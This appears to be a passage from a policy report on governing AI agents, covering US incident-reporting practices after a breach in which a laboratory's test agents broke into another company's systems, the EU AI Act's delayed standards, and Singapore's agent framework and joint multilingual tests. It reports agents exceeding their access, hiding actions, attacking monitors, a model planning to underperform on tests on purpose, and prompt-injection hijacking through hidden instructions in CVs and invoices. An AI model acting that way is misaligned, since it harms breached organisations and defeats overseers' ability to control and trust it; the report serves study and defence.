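Under the reporting practices, a laboratory should first notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including the owners of systems the agents only passed through on the way to another target. It should share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the breach there. It should also meet any legal duty to report, and then voluntarily tell NIST's center and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why.

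The public should also hear the details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That phrase would not clearly rule out a 72-day delay.

Near-miss reports are particularly useful to people who write standards because they show which controls are failing before anyone gets hurt. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already learn from incidents this way. But reports have to be comparable. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA revised its form for ordinary cyber incidents in November to use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that its staff can spot connections between cases. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted common formats and consistent terms for AI incidents.

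Voluntary reports would still be a poor way to compare companies. A company that monitors its agents well finds more incidents than one that barely looks, so it appears less safe. The number of runs also matters, since ten incidents in a thousand runs are much more worrying than ten in a million. A reporting standard should therefore probably have companies give the number of runs and describe their monitoring alongside each incident count. Because reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could still choose not to report.

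Mandatory reporting would help with that, but it has been slow to arrive. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November. Companies had complained about its scope and cost. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

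### How quickly the guidance came

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices 95 days after the attack ended and 51 days after the outside reviewers reported. ISO normally allows a project more than eleven times as long as those 95 days. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grew by about 70% over the same 95 days.

However, work on the practices began before the breach. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to add AI to its existing guidance on incident response, and NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two months before the breach. Counted from the plan, the practices took about 15 months, long enough for the time horizon to grow 13-fold at the same rate.

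Almost a year before the attack, the research institute RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which called for emergency protocols for cases in which people fail to restrain an autonomous AI system. Japan's AI Safety Institute also argues that established incident frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting can't be observed. One framework it names is NIST's SP 800-61, the guide that the new practices build on.

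The last stage was quick partly because the agencies could build on that guide and on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and because they took comments from a task group of NIST's AI consortium instead of holding an international ballot. They also imposed no duties, so companies had little reason to resist.

Earlier publication might not have prevented the breach. Independent experts told CyberScoop that the companies' test environments lacked outside monitoring and adequate technical controls. Limiting access and restricting network connections were standard security advice long before 2026, which supports Bengio and colleagues' argument that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The companies had plenty of money and expertise but did not apply these existing standards.

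### Criticism of the practices

The practices are voluntary, so a laboratory can ignore them without penalty, and the agencies state that the practices are not legal or compliance guidance. The practices may still gain force indirectly. The law firm writing in the National Law Review expects the definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and thinks the practices will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. After another breach, a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had not followed them. The firm's lawyers advise on such matters, and no court has yet tested their prediction.

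Parnes objects that the agencies wrote the practices for the laboratories and gave very little help to the organisations that the laboratories' agents break into. This seems largely right. Under the practices, a victim should receive a notice, a timeline and transcripts, but it has to work out for itself what to do with them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, tries to fill part of this gap with a readiness check that companies can use to see whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what obligations they have to their customers.

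Parnes also criticises the exclusion of actions caused by attackers. A victim may be unable to tell from its own logs whether an agent acted on its own or was hijacked, so it can't easily decide which guidance applies. The exclusion makes sense for the laboratory, however, because a hijacked agent needs better defences against attackers, while an agent that breaks limits without being told to may need different training. Putting both in one category would make the incident counts less informative.

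Parnes also complains that the practices leave out identity records, which would show which agent used which account and on whose authority. Hugging Face's experience suggests why these records matter, since OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible. The logs that the agencies want laboratories to keep would help once a laboratory knows it is involved, but they wouldn't help a victim find the right laboratory. The agencies do cite existing guidance on protecting identity tokens, and workshop participants asked for better management of agents' accounts and permissions. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he may benefit if victims spend more on investigating breaches.

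The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. Guidance for other cases may have to wait until NIST updates its incident guide. MeriTalk reports that the update may have one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

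The agencies want laboratories to bring in independent auditors, but critics say OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few little-known groups, such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms know far more about break-ins, while METR has more experience of how agents behave in tests, so an investigation of the July breach could have used both.

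### The UN panel's reading of the breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, devoted its first thematic brief to the breach. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present in July.

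The panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it is more worried about training, because current methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The ten practices deal mostly with Bengio's third condition. They restrict what an agent can access and detect when it oversteps its limits. Apart from training-safe recovery, they do little about its goals.

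Bengio's description may make the July agents sound more ambitious than they were. According to METR, they were mainly trying to learn about a scoring system, which is far from trying to escape human control permanently. But even this narrow goal led hundreds of agents to enter another company's systems, and the panel points out that this was not an isolated case of misaligned goals.

The panel also doubts that safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. NIST, the NSA and CISA partly anticipate this when they tell operators to expect agents to exploit mistakes and attack monitors. The objection applies more strongly to their advice on recovery. They suggest checking a repair by replaying the agent's recorded steps to see whether the new controls would have caught them. This check has the same weakness as a fixed set of hijacking attacks, because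 it tests only the route one agent took, and a more capable agent may find another.

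## The EU AI Act and the standards it relies on

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding law, unlike the voluntary US incident practices. But the Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards, and by late 2026 only one of them had legal effect. EU legislators have postponed the duties that depend on those standards to December 2027 and August 2028.

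### How a private document gets legal force

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives an estimate that 10% to 15% of all AI systems are high-risk.

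The Act states what the provider of a high-risk system must achieve but gives little detail on how. For example, the provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, a term the Act doesn't define. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from a recognised standards organisation, and one of the organisation's committees drafts it. The Commission then checks the draft against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legislation.

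From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law.

For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. If the standard is vague, the provider also chooses the criteria for that assessment.

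### One standard in three and a half years

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which had existed since 2021, had until April 2025 to deliver them. It missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing on the law's timetable.

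The committee couldn't adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and the objective of its management system differ from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

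In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry stage, it could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with their comments in the next edition. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

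The main standards had reached these stages by late 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Entered public enquiry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 28 May 2026 | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |

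Both planned dates fall after the emergency target, but they come from catalogue entries made when the drafts entered enquiry. The logging draft reached enquiry more than 15 months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and the cybersecurity draft was eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Planned dates can be too pessimistic, however. The catalogue once gave January 2027 for EN 18286, which came out six months before that. EN 18286 did not use the main shortcut of skipping the formal vote, since the catalogue records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

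When the Commission made its request, GPT-4 was a leading model, with a time horizon of three and a half minutes. By the time that vote closed, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which is already faster than the proposed average.

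### What the standards ask for

EN 18286 covers only the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the new standard "changes everything". *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the presumption of conformity applies to that article. The standard deals with management processes (governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle) and does not test the agent itself.

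The risk management draft should address the agent more directly. But according to *AI Risk Management*, the entry for the project from the German standards body DIN, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so providers have to set their own objective criteria. Two companies could therefore accept very different error rates for the same kind of agent and both comply.

This may cause problems when the Commission reviews the finished standard. Under its checklist, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, a standard could meet the second condition only by specifying the number of runs and the statistical method.

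Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standard-setting, gives bias in data as an example. A standard might require steps to detect and correct bias, but a company could complete every step and still sell a system that does harm.

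### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first date. Rules for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

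The deadlines were extended mainly because standards were missing and countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the rules to the publication of standards, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

The new date for recruitment leaves little time to apply the logging standard. If JTC 21 publishes it in late May 2027 as planned, and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, companies will have a little over three months before the duties begin. They can start work from the draft, but they won't know whether the final text will match it.

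### How the Act covers agents

The AI Act doesn't mention agents as a category. The Commission's most direct guidance is a short answer on its help desk for the Act, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* According to this answer, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks), and the agent as a whole is usually an "AI system". The rules for models and the rules for systems therefore both apply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view in April 2026.

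This approach avoids having to decide when a chatbot becomes an agent, but it makes an agent's purpose matter more than its capabilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. A simple program that ranks CVs would be high-risk, but the flight-booking agent would not, because travel booking isn't on the high-risk list. Its provider would not have to apply any of the standards above, even if the agent could spend thousands of euros without asking.

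An agent's abilities matter under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a model as posing "systemic risk", and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating agents' safety and security. On 20 July 2026, 13 days before the Act's transparency rules took effect, it published guidelines on those rules that explicitly cover AI agents as well as chatbots, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*.

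### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The agent reads CVs, questions applicants by chat, ranks them and invites the highest-ranked to interview. The Act divides responsibility among the three companies.

The developer of the language model is the model provider, and since August 2025 it has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give the software company enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has to test it and reduce that risk, but those duties concern large-scale harm and don't require it to check whether the model ranks older applicants lower for a job stacking shelves.

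That task falls to the software company, which is the system's provider. From December 2027 it has to manage risks to applicants, check its data for bias, make the agent keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. It must also meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Today it could rely on EN 18286 to show that its quality management complies. For everything else, it would have to make its own case that it complies, including on how many good applicants the agent may wrongly reject.

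The supermarket chain is the deployer. Under Article 26 of the Act, it must follow the software company's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it substantially modifies the agent, it takes on the provider's duties as well. It may be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. For example, letting the agent reject people without a manager's approval might take only one change in the settings, but it would greatly increase the risk.

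Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first. Whether this hijacking works depends on all three companies. The model provider knows how well the model resists such attacks, the software company chose the harness, and the supermarket decided how closely its managers check the rankings. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents worsen the existing gaps in what these companies know about one another's products. A standard test for hijacking could narrow those gaps, because the software company could demand the results from the model provider and pass them on to the supermarket. The test would fit most naturally in the cybersecurity standard, which is still a draft.

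At the end of 2026, very few of these protections apply to the applicant. Since August, the software company has had to ensure that applicants know they are chatting with an AI. The Act's bans on certain manipulative practices and other laws also apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which describes the rules for companies that provide agents, lists eight other areas of EU legislation, including data protection and product liability.

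The high-risk rules might not change much for this applicant after December 2027 either, because they cover a system sold before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The software company could avoid them by launching its agent in November 2027 and keeping the design the same. Agents rarely stay the same for long, which limits the exemption, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would always count as a significant design change. The exemption also gives the company a reason to delay safety improvements that would bring the agent under the rules.

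### The Code of Practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have no harmonised standards. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any, and it pointed companies to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Independent experts appointed by the Commission began writing the Code in September 2024, took comments on several drafts, and published it in July 2025. They finished in under a year, but two months after the date set in the Act.

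No national bodies had to vote on the Code, which saved time. It describes what developers should do but doesn't supply the tests. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. They commit to considering a model's ability to act autonomously and plan far ahead, the tools it can use, and how much human oversight it will have. When they evaluate a model, they should give it tools and a harness similar to those it will have when deployed, and try to stop it from deliberately underperforming.

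These are sensible answers to problems testers have met, such as the o3 model's plan to answer test questions incorrectly on purpose. But the Code doesn't set a common threshold for acceptable risk. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, as the draft risk management standard lets providers do. The Code also needs a lot of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a whole report on a single commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for dividing up four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

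Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories on the Commission's first list, published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

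The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it and has no good alternative way to comply risks a fine.

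The Code also faced a dispute over industry influence. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 campaign groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, were preparing a complaint alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

### Who should write the detail

Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised JTC 21, and this criticism is more serious because harmonised standards have legal effects that the Code lacks. The group used LinkedIn profiles and other online sources to identify 143 people who claimed to work on the committee. Of these, 54 came from corporations and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

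The Commission disputes the claim that industry dominates. It cites a March 2025 committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But two months before the survey, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. Neither count is reliable, since one includes only people who advertise their role and the other depends on who answered the questionnaire. They may also classify self-employed consultants differently.

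Outsiders can't settle the matter, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert and has no record of their employers. A multinational company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, saw experts who came from different countries but worked for the same company defend each other's comments. If this is common, what looks like agreement among countries may sometimes be the view of one company.

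These complaints matter more than they would for a standard on the strength of lifts, because JTC 21's standards deal with fundamental rights. According to researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show respect for those rights. How much bias to accept in a recruitment agent is a political question, and employees of companies that sell such agents are helping to decide it.

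The Commission replies that companies' central role is reasonable because they are the main users of the standards, and because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical skills and industry expertise. As checks on them, it notes that seven of its officials observe the committee, that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The EU also funds consumer, trade union and environmental groups to take part in standardisation, though the trade unions' grant averages only €366,000 a year for all subjects.

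The Commission weakens its own argument by insisting that it has enough expertise to review the AI standards without outside consultants. If so, its officials could presumably write some of the detail themselves, although writing a standard takes much more work than reviewing one. The Act lets the Commission issue "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but that it might publish guidance to fill gaps.

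It might be better for industry experts to design the test for a recruitment agent and for legislators or a public authority to set the pass mark. The experts know how to measure differences in rejection rates between groups of applicants, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how large a difference the law should allow.

More openness would help in any case. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or members' affiliations, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It also argues that publishing drafts would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. That commercial argument is much weaker for members' affiliations than for drafts, which the two organisations sell once finished. In November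 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the critics at least in part (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Whom the delay protects

The case for postponing the high-risk rules is that companies would have had to follow requirements without knowing how to meet them. A large developer can pay lawyers to work out what counts as an "acceptable" risk, but a small recruitment software company may not be able to. Companies might also have interpreted the rules differently, and enforcement would have been patchy because some national authorities were not in place. The rules might therefore have done little for job applicants.

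But if an agent wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, that person won't get the job when the rules take effect later. The extra 16 months protect companies from uncertainty by leaving applicants with the risk of wrongful rejection. Some of the duties also didn't need a finished standard. A supermarket can put a manager in charge of its agent and tell applicants about it without a technical specification. Legislators could have kept those duties on the original schedule and postponed only the ones that depend on measurement.

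The postponement also gives some of the companies represented on JTC 21 an incentive to slow work on the standards. They benefit when the high-risk rules start later, and late standards were a reason for the delay. There is no public evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose. Fixed dates should reduce the incentive, but only if companies believe that legislators won't move them again.

The EU has delayed its legal protections until the standards exist, while companies remain free to sell more capable agents. Under the waiting claim, capability would be held back instead.

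## Singapore's agent framework and testing across countries

The EU wrote binding rules first and is still waiting for most of the standards meant to support them. Singapore began with voluntary guidance on AI agents, which it launched in January 2026 and revised in May. It has also led other governments in joint tests of agents, and the results suggest that no country should rely on another's test scores yet.

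### Guidance for companies that deploy agents

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the country's framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

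The second version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out on 20 May, 118 days after the first, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts:

- assessing an agent's risks and limiting them before deployment;
- making particular people accountable for the agent;
- building technical controls, testing the agent and monitoring it in use;
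- giving users the information and training they need.

The revised guidance also covers risks that arise when several agents interact, ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention, and a process for reviewing changes to an agent. IMDA took about four months to revise it, while ISO allows three years for a project. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about once during IMDA's revision and nine times during an ISO project. But IMDA had an easier job, because it didn't have to get anyone to agree on a test or a pass mark.

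### An office agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture importer wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices in its email, match them with orders and pay them from the company's bank account.

IMDA separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides what to do. An agent can do more harm if it handles sensitive data, connects to outside systems or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely to make mistakes if the task is complex, it plans its own steps, or it reads material from untrusted sources. The invoice agent has nearly all of these features, so the importer might reasonably let it prepare payments but have a person send them.

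A middle course is to sort tasks by risk. Dayos, an automation company that contributed a case study, did this for its internal IT requests. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It never handles the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. The importer could let its agent pay small invoices from known suppliers, require approval when a supplier's bank details have changed, and keep the agent away from the supplier list.

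#### Permissions

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The agent should get only the permissions its task needs, for a limited time, and its permissions shouldn't exceed those of the person who authorised it. For example, if a clerk can pay up to €5,000, her agent shouldn't be able to pay more.

IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. An agent may misread the instruction "never pay more than €5,000", or a hijacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. If the bank rejects larger transfers from the agent's account, the limit holds whatever the agent does. The importer would also need a daily limit, because a hijacked agent could otherwise send ten payments of €4,900. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, caps the combined bank transfer its payroll agent makes each month. It also keeps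 salaries and account numbers in secure hardware the agent can't read, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing them.

#### Human approval

IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above an amount the deployer chooses. With 400 invoices a month, approving every one would bring back much of the work the agent was supposed to save. It would also encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right.

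IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and showing the risk clearly. For example, a busy clerk would find "€4,200 to a supplier whose account number changed last week" much more useful than a page of logs. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change the agent's proposals. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. If 1% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject only about four a month, and a careless one might reject one or none. The importer would learn more by occasionally adding a fake bad invoice and seeing whether the clerk catches it.

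#### Testing

IMDA wants deployers to check before launch whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. They should test the whole workflow repeatedly, in realistic conditions and with varied data. The importer's tests could include duplicate invoices, suppliers with similar names, and invoices containing hidden instructions.

A sandbox run by Google and Singaporean agencies shows why testers should read the agent's reasoning as well. An agent filling in social assistance applications often included unnecessary personal details. The logs showed that it sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had been given. The testers could then write more specific instructions.

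IMDA doesn't specify how many test runs to do or what failure rate is acceptable. By the calculation used earlier for misused cards, 300 test payments without an error would support a claim that fewer than 1% go wrong. At 400 invoices a month, that could still mean up to four bad payments a month.

The importer should introduce the agent gradually, monitor it, and review it again when the model or its tools change. Staff should know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They should also keep enough bookkeeping skill to pay suppliers without the agent.

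The framework is therefore mostly a management standard. One company could require approval above €100 and another above €50,000, and both could say they had followed it. There is also little evidence yet that it prevents harm. Case studies from two contributors describe savings but give no error rates. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences, and Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

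### The joint tests

Singapore also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, which has run three joint tests. The institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents. The network published an account of it in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and the full report is dated January 2026.

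*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants in the third exercise as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part, although the testers used its center's version of one benchmark. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents, and they kept the models anonymous.

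#### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its testers adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and participants translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks, with simulated tools so that no agent could do real damage. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but came with an attempt to hijack the agent. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague or easy to handle unsafely, such as emailing someone who shares a name with another contact.

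People judged each trajectory as a pass or a fail. Model A, a larger closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open one, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's earlier test of chatbots, the best pass rates were about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and tasks differed between the two tests, but they think agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots.

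These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't get its tools to work on a vague but innocent task. About 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report each kind of task separately.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even if the material contained a hidden attack. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, suspects the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

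Two other AI models also graded the trajectories. The better one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges considered the request innocent. They were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If a judge disagreed on 25% of tasks and always erred in the agent's favour, it would turn a true pass rate of 40% into 65%.

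#### Hacking tests and their settings

The UK led the cybersecurity part. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles and changed the settings to see which ones affected the scores.

| Choice of method | What the testers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | InterCode and the harder Cybench | Model E solved about 68% and 11%; Model F about 57% and 8% |
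| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%; Model F's changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Tools | With and without direct access to Python or a command line | No significant effect overall, because the agents found workarounds |

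Settings need to be checked for each model, because one that is harmless for one model can lower another's score. (The report's list of key findings attributes the drop at high temperatures to Model F, apparently by mistake.) The token result may not hold for newer agents, since they can make better use of a larger token budget.

On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The main fraud and leakage figures come from a single run of each task, so another run might have changed many individual results. Even if repeated runs always gave the same result, a score near 50% on 156 tasks would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between languages.

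The hacking tests had faulty tasks too. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle were to open `encrypt.txt`, but the file was called `encrypt.py`. This error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A stronger agent could probably have solved those tasks another way, but a country that used these scores to buy agents might have underestimated both models.

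### Accepting another country's result

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore tests the invoice agent in English, and the importer then opens an office in Nairobi, where staff and suppliers write in Kiswahili. Kenya would have to decide whether to accept the Singaporean result.

Kenya could probably accept some of the laboratory's evidence. If the laboratory showed that the bank rejects any transfer above €5,000, that result shouldn't depend on the language of the invoice. A result showing that the agent recognises fraudulent requests may not hold in Kiswahili. The joint tests found no consistent pattern in how safety carried over from one language to another, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which AI judges disagreed with people most. Kenya would need at least some local tests, with Kiswahili speakers checking the grades.

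The joint tests don't show whether two laboratories would get the same result in the same language. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, and the other participants mostly translated and graded. The institutes that ran the hacking tests first checked that their set-ups matched, but then varied different settings. Grading and analysis alone can produce different results. For Model A in English, the Canadian team reports a pass rate of 57.1% and the French team reports 60%.

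The obvious next experiment would be for two institutes to test the same agent with the same harness, settings and scoring rules, without seeing each other's scores. If the scores still differed widely, it would be too early for the institutes to recognise each other's results.

Even if the measurement is reliable, Kenya could accept Singapore's finding that the agent obeys 2% of hidden instructions and still decide that this isn't safe enough. Countries can therefore recognise each other's test results much more easily than each other's certificates, because a certificate also includes a decision about acceptable risk.

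Recognition would also need an expiry date. Six months passed between the first account of the joint tests and the full report, and at four months per doubling, the time horizon nearly tripled in that time. If the Canadian team is right about Farsi, an old result could wrongly certify an agent as safe when it had only been incompetent.

### International standards and a proposed treaty

The other international efforts are at very different stages, and none of them has created a legal duty for companies.

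| Effort | What it produces | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by government institutes | Trial test methods | Exercise finished; no common standard or duty to use it |
| ITU security study group | Technical standards | 25 work items on agents, up from eight a year earlier |
| ITU focus group on identity | Specifications for the study group | Launched in July 2026 |
| Call for Control | Political commitments and requests | Signed by 22 leaders |
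| UN convention | Possible duties for the states that join | Proposal |

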